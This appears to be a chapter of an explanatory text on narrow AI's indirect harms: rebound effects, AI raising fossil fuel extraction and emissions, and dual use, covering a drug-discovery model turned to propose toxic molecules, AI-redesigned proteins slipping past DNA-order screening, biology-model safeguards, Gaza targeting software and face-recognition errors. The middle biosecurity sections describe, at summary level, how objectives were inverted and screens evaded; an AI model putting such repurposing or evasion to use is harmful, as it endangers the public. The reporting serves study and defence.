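A tool can also do harm through prices, even when everyone who uses it behaves sensibly. Software that saves fuel makes transport cheaper, so people buy more transport. Oil also becomes cheaper to produce when software helps companies find it faster, so people burn more of it. Either effect can cancel part of what AI saves elsewhere, and together they might cancel all of it.

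### Rebound

The rebound effect is the share of an efficiency saving that disappears because people use the cheaper service more. If r is that share:

net saving = engineering saving × (1 − r)

The engineering saving is the energy people would save if they went on using the service exactly as before.

Suppose routing software cuts the fuel a haulage company needs for each delivery by 10 per cent. The company burns 1,000 litres of diesel a day, so the software would save 100 litres a day if the number of deliveries stayed the same. But the company lowers its prices a little, and customers order 4 per cent more deliveries. It now burns 1,000 × 0.90 × 1.04 = 936 litres a day, a saving of only 64 litres. The extra deliveries use the other 36 litres, so the rebound, r, is 36 per cent. If deliveries had grown by more than about 11 per cent, the company would have burned more diesel than it did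 without the software, which economists call backfire.

Researchers have measured this direct rebound most often for driving. *The rebound effect in road transport*, an OECD paper that pools 1,138 estimates from 76 studies, puts it at about 12 per cent in the short run and 32 per cent in the long run. Indirect effects add to this. The haulage company's customers may spend the money they save on a flight, and reduced demand for diesel lowers the price for everyone else.

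Estimates for a whole economy are higher and much less certain. The economist David Stern (2020) wrote that nobody had a definitive figure, though some evidence suggested a large effect. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) estimates that almost all the energy saved by an efficiency gain in the United States is lost within about three years, and that the largest rebounds in the 1990s exceeded 100 per cent. The method has to separate efficiency gains from everything else that affects energy use, output and prices, which is hard with national statistics.

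The IEA estimates that AI could save 13.5 exajoules a year. If that is an engineering saving, which doesn't account for rebound, a rebound (r) of 32 per cent would reduce it to 9.2 exajoules. A rebound of 75 per cent would reduce it to 3.4 exajoules, about as much as the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030.

Repairing methane leaks and routing aircraft to avoid forming contrails should keep nearly all their benefit, because neither makes an energy service noticeably cheaper. Rebound is more likely with route planners, building controls and self-driving cars, because they make travel or comfort cheaper. Water use can rebound too, since a farmer who needs less water per hectare may irrigate more hectares.

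The widest form of rebound is economic growth. In a projection from MIT Sloan (2026), AI raises world output by 25 per cent and expected warming in 2100 rises from 3.3 to 3.6 degrees. Sterman and Turliuk (2026), in *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, add that even if AI's savings eventually offset the "carbon debt" from its emissions today, the warming caused in the meantime will last for decades or longer. Both expect rebound to be a much smaller problem under strong climate policies, and MIT Sloan says a meaningful carbon price could still keep warming below 2 degrees.

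### Why cheaper extraction raises output

When AI lowers the cost of producing fuel, producers keep some of the saving as profit and pass some on to buyers as a lower price. How much more fuel people burn depends on two elasticities. The supply elasticity, es, is the percentage by which producers raise output when the price rises by 1 per cent relative to their costs. The demand elasticity, ed, is the percentage by which buyers cut their use when the price rises by 1 per cent.

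Let c be the percentage fall in unit cost, p the percentage change in price and q the percentage change in output. For small changes:

producers: q = es × (p + c)

buyers: q = −ed × p

Output has to equal consumption, so the two expressions are equal. Solving them gives:

p = −c × es / (es + ed)

q = c × (es × ed) / (es + ed)

For a 10 per cent fall in unit cost, some illustrative values are:

| Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity | Change in price | Change in output |
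|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −5.0% | +2.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | −1.7% | +0.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −8.3% | +0.8% |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | −8.0% | +4.0% |

If producers can hardly expand, as in the second row, they keep most of the gain as profit. If buyers hardly respond to lower prices, as in the third row, they pay less but burn little more. Output rises substantially only when both producers and buyers respond. That is more likely over ten years than over one, because drivers have time to buy larger cars and oil companies have time to open new fields.

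*Climate Policy and The Energy Transition* (2026) finds a stronger response in a separate economic model. It simulates a 1 per cent gain in the productivity of fossil energy in an economy without a carbon tax. The price of fossil energy falls by about 0.9 per cent, households use about 0.6 per cent more of it, and their demand for renewable energy falls by about 0.4 per cent. But extraction rises by only 0.03 per cent, presumably because companies can supply more energy from the fuel they already extract. A tool that raises extraction directly could have quite different effects.

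### What oil companies use AI for

Exploration begins with a seismic survey, in which a crew sends sound waves into the ground and records the echoes from the layers of rock. Computers turn the echoes into a three-dimensional image, and specialists look for shapes that might have trapped oil or gas. A narrow neural network can learn to mark these shapes from images that specialists have already labelled, as UNEP's detector learned to mark methane plumes.

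According to the consulting firm BCG, AI cuts the time needed to process a seismic survey from a year to about two weeks (Inside Climate News, *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution*). The Norwegian company Equinor used AI and new seismic technology to reprocess old surveys of the country's continental shelf. Its technology chief credits the sharper images with 27 discoveries (Hofmann, 2026, *AI Was Supposed to Cut Emissions*), but nobody can say how many of them Equinor would have made anyway.

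Once a company has chosen a site, models that use measurements from the drill can help keep the well inside the layer that holds the oil. Axios' *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions* (2026) reports that the big service companies SLB, Halliburton and Baker Hughes all use AI to guide drilling and place wells. Later, learned models can forecast a well's output, suggest pump settings and warn of failures. Scotten's *The Hidden AI Carbon Emissions That Aren’t Being Counted* (2026) says that Devon Energy reported a 25 per cent improvement in production after it began monitoring its American rigs with machine learning. In Australia, Woodside's maintenance software cut one modelling job on an offshore platform from five days to under two hours, according to TechRepublic's *Could AI Increase Fossil Fuel Emissions in APAC Oil and Gas?* (2026), which adds that this does not show that Woodside's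 emissions have risen.

The oil and gas industry expects large gains from AI. The research firm Rystad Energy estimates that digital technology and AI could be worth almost $500 billion to producers between 2026 and 2030, about half from lower costs and half from higher production (JPT, *Rystad Puts Benefits of Digitalization, AI in Upstream Oil and Gas*). IET's *AI could drive more fossil fuel emissions than it avoids* gives figures from the bank Goldman Sachs, and Greenberg's *AI Net Climate Impact Could Be More Negative Than We Thought* gives figures from the International Energy Agency.

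| Estimate by | Effect on costs | Effect on recoverable reserves |
|---|---|---|
| IEA | Deepwater drilling 10% cheaper | Up 5% |
| Goldman Sachs | New US wells about 30% cheaper | US oil up 8–20% |
| Rystad | Average US land well about 10% cheaper; deepwater wells typically 15–20% | – |

Goldman Sachs's and Rystad's estimates for American wells differ threefold, so these figures are rough. Drilling is only part of the cost of a barrel, so a 30 per cent saving on drilling means a smaller value of c. Rystad thinks AI will mostly bring average operators closer to the best, because the leading American shale companies are already near the physical limits of drilling.

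Oil companies also find AI hard to adopt. *Counting own goals* (Roussilhe, Dromard and Mitra, 2026) cites an industry review of 20 years of digital oilfields. The review rated only cloud computing, regulatory control and wellhead sensors as mature as of 2024, and placed deep learning among the technologies that companies were still scaling up. Rystad also names deployment at scale as the main barrier.

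### How much a contract really adds

In 2019 Microsoft and ExxonMobil announced a partnership for the Permian Basin, a large shale field in Texas and New Mexico. Microsoft would supply XTO Energy, an ExxonMobil subsidiary, with sensors for its wellheads, cloud servers to analyse the readings, and dashboards for managing hundreds of wells. The companies said this could raise output by as much as 50,000 barrels a day (Atkin, 2026, *AI’s climate problem is worse than we thought*).

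Roussilhe and colleagues converted the barrels into emissions. They allowed for 15 per cent downtime and used an American government figure of 432 kilograms of carbon dioxide per barrel:

50,000 × 365 × 0.85 × 0.432 tonnes = 6.7 million tonnes a year

That equals 43 per cent of the emissions Microsoft reported for its whole business in 2024, under the accounting method that credits it for buying clean power. Microsoft does not normally report emissions of this kind.

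The figure is gross, because it treats every extra barrel as one that nobody would otherwise have burned. In fact the extra oil slightly lowers the world price, and some other producers respond by pumping less. If one company adds a small quantity of oil to the market, the same two elasticities give:

net extra barrels = gross extra barrels × ed / (es + ed)

If supply and demand respond equally to price, half the extra barrels replace oil that other producers would have sold. *Partners, Not Rivals*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, describes the same process in reverse. A policy that keeps oil in the ground raises the price, which encourages production elsewhere.

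In *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, Fell, Gordon and Conway's central estimates are that withholding a barrel of oil reduces emissions by 40 to 50 per cent of the barrel's gross life-cycle emissions, depending on how polluting the withheld oil and its substitutes are. Emissions fell in nearly 99 per cent of their 1.53 million simulations. They studied withheld barrels, but small additions should work in much the same way in the opposite direction. On that assumption, the ExxonMobil contract would add 2.7 to 3.4 million tonnes a year instead of 6.7 million.

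Even this figure may be too high, because the 50,000 barrels were a forecast in an announcement, and XTO might have raised its output with another supplier's software. On the other hand, the 432 kilograms does not reflect the extra energy it takes to extract shale oil compared with conventional oil.

The error grows with the scale of the claim. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates that AI-powered analysis could help companies extract another 470 to 1,000 billion barrels from existing fields by 2050. Roussilhe and colleagues calculate that this would mean 18 to 38 billion extra barrels a year and up to 16.6 billion tonnes of emissions, and they call such figures "unrealistic, or even absurd". The world now burns about 37 billion barrels a year, so the price would collapse long before anyone sold that much more.

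Chevron will build a large gas-fired power plant in Texas for Microsoft's data centres. According to Grist's *AI could help fossil fuel companies create more emissions*, a republished *Wired* report, the Chevron executive Jeff Gustavson told analysts in June 2026 that his company would also "use some of that compute" for its own AI. A spokesperson said the two companies had worked together for years on Chevron's "digital transformation". Neither company gave a figure for extra production, so outsiders cannot repeat the ExxonMobil calculation for Chevron.

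### A global estimate of enabled emissions

Enabled emissions are the extra greenhouse gases that result when AI makes fossil fuel extraction cheaper or more productive. Will Alpine, Nathan Geldner, Holly Alpine and Maksym Chepeliev published one of the first global estimates of them in the journal *npj Climate Action* in August 2026. The Alpines resigned from Microsoft in 2024 over its work for oil companies and now run the Enabled Emissions Campaign, which wants technology companies held accountable for such work. Geldner is an independent researcher, and Chepeliev works at Purdue University's centre for trade modelling.

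The researchers' simulation covers the whole world economy, so a change in one industry's costs affects prices, demand and investment in the others. They collected data and forecasts on how much AI helps fossil fuel and renewable energy companies. For fossil fuels, they used the companies' own reports of gains from AI, according to Grist. They converted the gains into "productivity shocks", in which an industry produces more from the same inputs. They varied these shocks across 64 scenarios, from no AI to heavy use, and aligned the results with the IEA's projections for 2035.

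When AI spread at a similar pace in both industries, carbon dioxide emissions rose by 0.47 to 1.8 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) a year, or 1.2 to 4.8 per cent of energy-related emissions in 2024. *Artificial intelligence may accelerate oil extraction, but also increase emissions*, a Ukrainian news summary of the study, gives several further results:

| Scenario | Extra CO₂ a year |
|---|---|
| AI improves fossil fuel production only | 0.6–2.4 gigatonnes |
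| AI improves fossil fuels and renewables | 0.47–1.8 gigatonnes |
| With a carbon price of $80 a tonne | about 0.7 gigatonnes |
| With a carbon price of $308 a tonne | about 0.1 gigatonnes |

The first two rows show that AI's help to renewables cancels only about a quarter of the harm. This fits the study's finding that AI would have to raise productivity four to five times as much in renewable energy as in fossil fuels just to keep emissions level. Fossil fuels still supply over 80 per cent of the world's primary energy, so the same percentage gain affects far more energy there than in renewables. An oil company can also apply software to a field that is already producing, while a wind developer may still be waiting for permits. The carbon-price rows show only what AI adds, and a high carbon price would also cut emissions from everything else.

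These results come from models rather than measurements. A simple check suggests that the lower end is plausible. If the cost of producing oil fell by 10 per cent and the elasticities of supply and demand were both 0.5, output would rise by 2.5 per cent. In a world market of about 100 million barrels a day, that would add roughly 0.4 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide a year from oil alone. The upper end would require much larger cost savings, a stronger response from producers and buyers, or a large contribution from coal and gas.

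Holly Alpine told Axios that emissions fell only in scenarios where fossil fuels gained nothing from AI. But if emissions would break even when renewables gained four to five times as much as fossil fuels, the scenarios with some fossil gain cannot have gone far beyond that ratio. They show what happens when AI helps the two industries by roughly comparable amounts, and do not rule out a larger gain for renewables.

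The popular comparison with data centres also needs correcting. Public Citizen's *New Peer-Reviewed Study Finds that AI Boosts Fossil Fuels More than Renewables*, a statement by a campaign group, puts enabled emissions "considered in isolation" at 3.3 to 13.3 times the current emissions of data centres. Those ratios match the range of 0.6 to 2.4 gigatonnes, which leaves out AI's help to renewables. Inside Climate News and Scotten apply them to the net range, but the ratio for that range would be about 2.6 to 10. The study is aligned with 2035, when the IEA expects data centres to cause around 0.35 gigatonnes of emissions. The net effect is 1.3 to 5 times that amount.

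### Replies from industry and researchers

The American Petroleum Institute, the main US oil industry lobby, told Axios that American companies were producing more energy while reducing emissions through better technology and operating practices. One could argue in support that AI can help a company cut leaks and waste at its own sites, and that the company's cleaner oil may displace dirtier oil from elsewhere.

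Both arguments are sound in principle and can be tested with numbers. Suppose each barrel of oil causes 500 kilograms of emissions, 100 from producing it and 400 from burning it. A company uses AI to raise its output from 100 barrels to 105, and half of the extra oil displaces other producers' barrels.

- If nothing else changes, world emissions rise by 2.5 barrels' worth, or 1,250 kilograms.
- If the displaced barrels are dirtier, at 600 kilograms each, the rise is still 1,000 kilograms.
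- If AI also cuts the company's production emissions by about 12 per cent, the rise disappears, even with displaced barrels at 500 kilograms.

Displacing other oil is therefore not enough to support the industry's case unless that oil is about twice as polluting, which is unlikely because burning causes most of the emissions from any barrel. The case might hold for a company that used AI mainly to find leaks, which could lower emissions overall, but using it mainly to drill would raise them. TechRepublic sensibly advises companies to track production and emissions separately.

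Companies may not use AI mainly for leaks. TechRepublic cites the IEA's estimate that existing technology could cut methane from fossil fuel operations in South and Southeast Asia by more than half, and that 60 per cent of the reductions would cost producers nothing overall. Under current policies, the IEA expects a fall of only 10 per cent by 2030. In *Expert Assessment* (2025), two specialists interviewed about AI in oil and gas both thought efficiency gains would be more likely to increase production than to reduce total emissions.

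Other replies concern what the Alpines' model leaves out. It doesn't include possible breakthroughs, such as fusion or batteries that store power for weeks. Michael Lazarus of the Stockholm Environment Institute, who advised the team, told Axios that he did not know how anyone could model them. The model also omits methane and data centres' own emissions, and including them would make the total worse.

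Brian Janous, a former Microsoft colleague of Holly Alpine who now develops data centres, thinks clean technology will outcompete fossil fuels anyway and that people should focus on using AI to help it. Savings on drilling will matter less if solar power and batteries become cheaper than fossil fuels at almost any price. But the savings still matter until then, and cheaper oil and gas would delay that shift.

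The study's most serious weakness may be its use of companies' own reports, which favour projects that went well, as they also do in claims about AI's climate benefits. If deep learning is still as immature in the oil industry as the review cited by Roussilhe and colleagues suggests, gains reported by a few leading companies may overstate what the whole industry will achieve. Bias in the figures for renewables could partly offset this.

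The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, who took no part in the study, told *Wired* that it was a credible attempt to answer the question, but that "nobody yet knows for sure". In *A short framing article about energy use and AI, just released*, he describes all the effects of using AI as deeply uncertain.

The IEA's potential saving of 1.4 gigatonnes in 2035 falls within the study's range of 0.6 to 2.4 gigatonnes of added emissions from fossil fuel production alone. Subtracting the saving from that range gives anything from a net fall of 0.8 gigatonnes to a net rise of 1.0, before any rebound. The comparison is rough because the two estimates use different methods and may overlap, and it doesn't show whether AI will raise or lower emissions.

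### The same tools, but different budgets

Fossil fuel and clean energy companies can use largely the same AI techniques. Koomey notes that AI could make either fossil fuel or geothermal energy cheaper to extract, and both depend on knowing what lies underground. Software that predicts pump failures on an oil platform needs only different training data to predict failures in a wind turbine. Some AI hardware also has a history in the oil industry. Roussilhe and colleagues point out that seismic processing was among the earliest uses of CUDA, the 2006 software that opened Nvidia's graphics chips to general calculation. They suggest that oil companies' early purchases may have helped finance the chips that now run AI, though they have not shown this.

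Many of the suppliers are the same too. Microsoft sells to oil companies and says that its technology supports decarbonisation throughout industry. A specialist in *Expert Assessment* notes that the company renamed its "AI in Oil & Gas" web page "AI in Energy" after public criticism. Some of the products are made specifically for oil companies. Holly Alpine told Atkin that technology companies have teams of engineers and salespeople who work only for the fossil fuel industry, writing code to help it expand production.

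Using international tables of what each industry buys from the others, Roussilhe and colleagues found that the oil and gas industry bought more than four times as much information and communication technology in 2022 as the renewable and nuclear energy industries did. Its purchases had grown from $20 billion in 2000 to $48 billion in 2022. The comparison covers far more than AI, including telephone services and printing, and it counts power stations that burn oil and gas as part of the oil and gas industry. It also cannot show that the purchases increased production. The gap is still striking because, according to figures the researchers cite, investment in renewable energy was twice that in fossil fuels by 2025.

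These sales matter much less to the sellers, since oil and gas made up only about 2 per cent of the technology sector's sales on average. Roussilhe and colleagues conclude that the sector could have given up this business without severe economic consequences.

Oil companies can afford to pay well because the gains go straight to them. At $60 a barrel, an extra 50,000 barrels a day would bring in about $1.1 billion a year. Rystad estimates that producers spent around $25 billion on digital technology and AI in 2025, and it expects the market to pass $35 billion by 2030. By contrast, UNEP gives its methane alerts away, and most people who benefit from a repaired leak will never be UNEP's customers.

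## How a beneficial tool is turned to harmful use

A network that marks possible oil traps in seismic images does much the same job as one that marks methane plumes in satellite images. Both are examples of dual use, meaning that they can serve beneficial or harmful ends. A narrow tool can answer only certain questions, but people can use the answers however they choose.

### One prediction, several uses

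Suppose a model predicts the chances of finding swordfish (S) and rare turtles (T) in each of three areas of sea. Turtles can drown in swordfish nets, so a careful fleet ranks the areas by S − T.

| Area | Swordfish (S) | Turtles (T) | S − T |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| South | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.5 |

The careful fleet goes to the middle area. A fleet that cares only about its catch ranks the areas by S and goes north, while a turtle poacher ranks them by T and goes south. All three use the same predictions. The developer cannot make the model useless to the poacher without making it useless to the careful fleet, because both need to know where the turtles are.

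American scientists built a real tool of this kind, EcoCast, for the swordfish fishery off California. It combines predictions for swordfish, leatherback turtles, sea lions and blue sharks, and fishery managers can change the weight of each.

Medicine has the same problem, because a program that helps chemists avoid poisonous drug candidates has to predict which molecules are poisonous. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes a similar point about biology, where a system that can identify a harmful mechanism may also be able to identify a therapy.

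Narrowness still gives some protection. A methane detector cannot design a virus, and a forecast of one wind farm's output is of little use to a criminal. The danger depends on whether someone could have a harmful use for the property a tool predicts.

Evidence of misuse differs in how far anyone has got in practice. Computer evidence shows that software can produce a harmful design or that a design can escape a check. Laboratory evidence shows that a physical product works as predicted. Evidence from use shows that somebody deployed a tool and how it affected people. Most of the public evidence of misuse for software that designs molecules and proteins comes from computers, while there is a good deal of evidence from use for software that selects people or places.

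### Toxic molecules on a computer

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, uses AI to search for medicines. The organisers of a Swiss arms control conference invited it to explain how someone might misuse such software. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the researchers admitted that they had never considered such misuse in their decades of work on human health.

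To prepare a talk, Fabio Urbina and colleagues took a program that normally penalised toxic molecules and made it reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that met their criteria, according to Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025). Some were known chemical weapons. Many others were new, and the software predicted that some of these would be more toxic than the known weapons.

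The researchers made none of the molecules and did not publish their structures, so their experiment provides only computer evidence. It shows convincingly that changing the objective can turn a medical search into a harmful one, but the 40,000 molecules are predictions, and there is good reason to expect many of them to be wrong. A search program picks the candidates with the highest predicted scores, and some of those scores are high only because the model has overestimated the property. The harder the program searches, the more of these overestimates it can find. Chemists likewise could learn little from GNoME's long list of predicted crystals about how many would be useful.

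In *A different shade of grey*, the data scientist Chris von Csefalvay (2022) called the fear of AI inventing chemical weapons "unreasonable", since the world already has enough of them. This is a fair objection to measuring danger by the number of new molecules. Someone who wants to cause harm and can already read about a known agent gains little from thousands of untested alternatives. The objection is weaker where a safeguard works by recognising what is already known, because a new design might escape it.

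The experiment changed how some people thought about these tools. The researchers briefed the White House science office, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. They also urged universities to teach science students about misuse, which the researchers' own training had not covered.

### Redesigned proteins and DNA orders

Proteins are chains of smaller molecules called amino acids, and genes carry the instructions for building them. A laboratory that wants to make a new protein often orders the DNA for it from a specialist company. Many of these companies run screening software, which compares each order with known hazards and flags suspicious orders for a person to check.

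Protein-design software, which biologists use to develop medicines and improve enzymes, complicates this check. It can propose a new sequence of amino acids that should fold into nearly the same shape as an existing protein. A team led by Microsoft scientists tested whether redesigned versions of harmful proteins would escape screening and reported the results in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025).

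Researchers used openly available software to generate roughly 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through several screening programs. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the programs flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the variants. One program flagged only about 23 per cent of the variants (Ticong, 2025, *'Up to 100%' of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*).

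The team then worked with screening companies on a fix, which took ten months and went to DNA suppliers around the world, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*. Two figures describe the result:

- Across all the variants, the average detection rate after the upgrades was 72 per cent, according to Ticong.
- Across the variants that computer measures rated more likely to work, it was 97 per cent, as Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, reported in an earlier version of the study.

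Science News reports the remaining 3 per cent as the share of variants missed, without mentioning that it applies only to the more plausible ones. The 97 per cent detection rate is still more useful than the lower rate for all variants, because a variant that does not work is no danger even if it passes the screen. Flagging every doubtful sequence would also delay honest customers. But the 97 per cent rate relies on computer predictions of which variants would work, and the team did not make any of the proteins to test them.

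The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall of Johns Hopkins University praised the study but asked which other weaknesses remained undiscovered. The researchers withheld some details and let a nonprofit decide who may see them. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, said no scientific publication had handled hazardous information this way before.

Design software also helped solve the problem, because the researchers could improve the screening programs only by using it to produce realistic test cases. If such software had been banned, the weakness would have mattered less, but researchers would also have lost their means of finding it.

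### Tests in the laboratory

Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) later studied the question in the laboratory rather than on a computer, in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*. They used AI to redesign harmless proteins, chosen as stand-ins for dangerous ones, and tested whether the new versions still did what the originals did.

Design software could produce proteins whose predicted structures resembled the original protein's, but these did not necessarily keep its activity. Ikonomova and colleagues concluded that the software could not reliably redesign a protein so that it both kept working and escaped screening. They also found that testing the designs took considerable time, skill and money.

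*Experimental evaluation of AI-driven protein design risks using safe biological proxies* is the best direct evidence on how serious the screening weakness was, and it is fairly reassuring. But it is becoming dated, because its revised abstract limits the conclusion to design models in common use in early 2024, when the work began. "Not reliably" also leaves room for occasional success, and newer models may do better. Several of the researchers, including Horvitz, also worked on the screening study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

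The broader evidence is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on the risks of general-purpose AI, notes that designs from AI tools often fail to work as intended. But it adds that testing these designs is much faster than designing by hand, so the tools can still speed up research. The review also describes a biology model that generated a substantially modified virus. The virus infects bacteria, not people, but the result shows that AI can design something as complex as a whole genome.

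Laboratory evidence about the most dangerous cases will probably stay scarce. Treaties restrict work on chemical and biological weapons, so scientists may be unable to test a dangerous design legally. They have to study harmless substitutes instead, and nobody can be certain that the results apply to the dangerous design.

### From a design to a weapon

Someone who wanted to use a design would still have to obtain materials, make the product, check that it worked and deliver it to victims, all without being caught or injured. Many experts think these steps are harder than finding a design. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet its attempts at biological attacks failed. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than the cult had hoped.

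If the practical steps are the main barrier, better design software adds little to the danger. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* cites these barriers as a reason for the substantial uncertainty about how much AI adds to real-world risk.

The limited evidence from use is also fairly reassuring. Twist Bioscience, a large supplier of made-to-order DNA, has referred fewer than five orders to the police in ten years. James Diggans, who is responsible for biosecurity there, told reporters that the number of people really trying to misuse such services may be very close to zero.

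Diggans speaks for a company that sells DNA, and he is a co-author of the screening study. His figure also counts only orders that looked suspicious, so it misses any that escaped the screen. But the screens were already good at recognising the original forms of harmful proteins, so if many people had been trying to order those, Twist should have seen more than a handful of cases. The figure is therefore some evidence that clumsy attempts are rare, but almost none about skilled attempts that used design software.

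How well practical barriers prevent misuse also depends on who is using the tool. A government with laboratories and trained staff can get past many obstacles that would stop an individual. According to Ticong, Drew Endy of Stanford University warned that focusing too much on software flaws could distract people from the larger threat of secret state weapons programmes.

General-purpose models might lower some of the barriers for individuals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one recent study in which models without safeguards gave substantially more help than internet access alone with harmless stand-ins for weapons tasks. Earlier studies had found little or no effect, but they were small and tested weaker models. Chat interfaces are also making specialised biology tools easier for inexperienced people to use, although there is little research on how much difference this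 makes. Experts still disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or makes people who already have the skills more efficient.

Narrow AI tools used to be hard to operate, which limited who could misuse them. When a developer connects such a tool to a general assistant, more people can use it, even though its abilities remain just as narrow.

### Safeguards in biology models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biology tools in which only 3 per cent had any form of safeguard. Another study it cites rated 23 per cent of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5 per cent of those were fully open source, so about 14 per cent of the highest-performing tools were both. These ratings are based on what the tools can do and who can get them, and do not show that anyone has misused them.

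Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is one of the better-known safeguards. Evo 2, a genome model, learned to predict the next letter in DNA from about 9 trillion letters drawn from all the major branches of life. Its makers left out viruses that can infect human cells. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) describes how this made the model worse at predictions about human viruses, as intended.

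Leaving viral data out of a protein model's training can hinder scientists developing vaccines, who may want the same predictions. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found that the omission weakens a model's abilities with viruses, but that this protection does not last. Filtering had held up comparatively well in earlier tests on language models, so developers should not assume that a safeguard will be equally durable in every kind of model.

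Another approach is to check what users ask for. NTI's *Risky Business* describes a very early version of a program that screens requests to protein-design tools before the tools create anything. NTI, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, presents it as a proof of principle and says both the method and its database of potentially harmful targets need more work.

Trump and colleagues explain why the usual forms of oversight have trouble with such models. A funder can read a research proposal, a safety committee can examine a laboratory procedure, and a customs officer can inspect a parcel, but a dangerous ability may lie in a model's weights, a private dataset or a combination of tools that each look ordinary. By the time an official has studied it, other laboratories may already be using it.

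### Selecting targets in Gaza

Military targeting provides much more evidence from actual use. The Israeli military built its targeting systems for war rather than repurposing civilian tools, but they use familiar methods, such as classifying images and ranking people by their similarity to known examples. Online shops rank customers in much the same way to predict who will buy a product.

One system, the Gospel, searches surveillance data for buildings, equipment and people that seem to belong to an enemy, and recommends targets to an analyst. Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023, said the system produced 100 targets a day during the May 2021 war, and that the military attacked about half of them. Analysts had previously found about 50 targets a year in Gaza. According to another account, only about 200 of the 1,500 targets that Israel struck in that war came from the Gospel.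 At Kohavi's rate, the military would have attacked about 550 of the system's targets over the war's 11 days, so the system's contribution is uncertain.

The Jewish Institute for National Security of America found a basic flaw in the targeting system's training data. A classifier needs examples of both targets and non-targets to learn the difference, but the data included only what analysts had judged to be targets. The analysts had thrown away the material they examined and rejected.

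Another system, Lavender, ranked individuals. Six Israeli intelligence officers described it to the magazines +972 and Local Call, which shared their accounts with the *Guardian* in 2024. They said it had at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The military approved its use for recommending targets after a sample of the list proved about 90 per cent accurate. If that rate held for the entire list, about 3,700 of the men were listed by mistake.

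One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and contributed nothing except a stamp of approval. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Spending an hour on each would take roughly 18 years of full-time work. As the software produced recommendations faster, the time needed for human review seemed more of an obstacle, as Gwern would predict.

The Israeli military disputed this account, saying it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database that lets analysts compare intelligence from different sources, and said its rules require them to examine each target independently. Both sides therefore agree that people approved the targets but disagree about how carefully those people checked.

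The officers also said that their commanders, rather than any classifier, chose to allow attacks on low-ranking militants in their family homes, often with unguided bombs that destroyed the whole building. In earlier wars, according to the *Guardian*, the military had not bombed the homes of junior militants. The military also had software that estimated how many civilians were still in a building. A commander might call off a strike because of such an estimate, but could also use it to stay within a high limit on civilian deaths. The military says that its technology helps it spare civilians, while critics cite the widespread destruction of residential areas as evidence against this.

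It is hard to divide the harm between the software and the institution, because each increased the other's effect. Suppose, as a simplified example, that analysts working by hand suggest 10 names a day, that software suggests 200, and that 10 per cent of the names are wrong in both cases. An office has time to check 10 names a day carefully, which catches four out of five mistakes among them. If it approves names quickly instead, it can get through all of them but catches no mistakes.

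| Source of names | How the office checks them | Wrong names approved per day |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | Carefully | 0.2 |
| Analysts | Quickly | 1 |
| Software | Carefully | 0.2 |
| Software | Quickly | 20 |

With careful checks, the software makes no difference to the number of mistakes. Quick approval of the analysts' names adds only 0.8 mistakes a day, but quick approval of the software's names adds 19.8. Nearly all the harm comes from combining the software with quick approval, and removing either would prevent most of it. The software's error rate is not the only cause, but the software did contribute, because without it the office could not have approved 200 names a day, however careless it was.

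The same combination could spread to other tasks. According to internal documents that *Haaretz* reported in 2026, Israeli surveillance drones carry software that detects and classifies targets and hands over tracking from one aircraft to another. One connected camera system can watch up to 80 square kilometres from a single aircraft. Rangers could use similar equipment to protect a nature reserve from poachers. A force that uses it over a city has to decide what counts as suspicious and what an alert permits its soldiers to do.

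### Matching faces

Police and border officials use face recognition to find suspects, and also to find missing people and victims of trafficking. Even an accurate program can mislead them if they are looking for very few people in a large crowd. The share of alerts that are correct is:

correct share = W × h / (W × h + O × f)

W is the number of wanted people who pass the camera, and h is the proportion of them that the program recognises. O is the number of other people who pass, and f is the proportion of them that it wrongly matches.

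Suppose 100,000 travellers cross a border, 10 of whom are wanted. A program that recognises 90 per cent of wanted people and wrongly matches one traveller in 1,000 gives 9 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so only 8 per cent of its alerts are right. A stricter setting that recognises 60 per cent of wanted people but wrongly matches only one traveller in 10,000 gives 6 correct alerts and about 10 false ones, so 38 per cent are right. The stricter setting wrongly flags about 90 fewer travellers but misses three more wanted people, and officials have to decide which matters more.

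Police can arrest the wrong person when they trust a facial recognition match too much. In January 2020, Detroit officers arrested Robert Williams at home, in front of his family, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a poor image from the shop's security camera to his driving licence photograph. The police held him for about 30 hours before it became clear that he was the wrong man.

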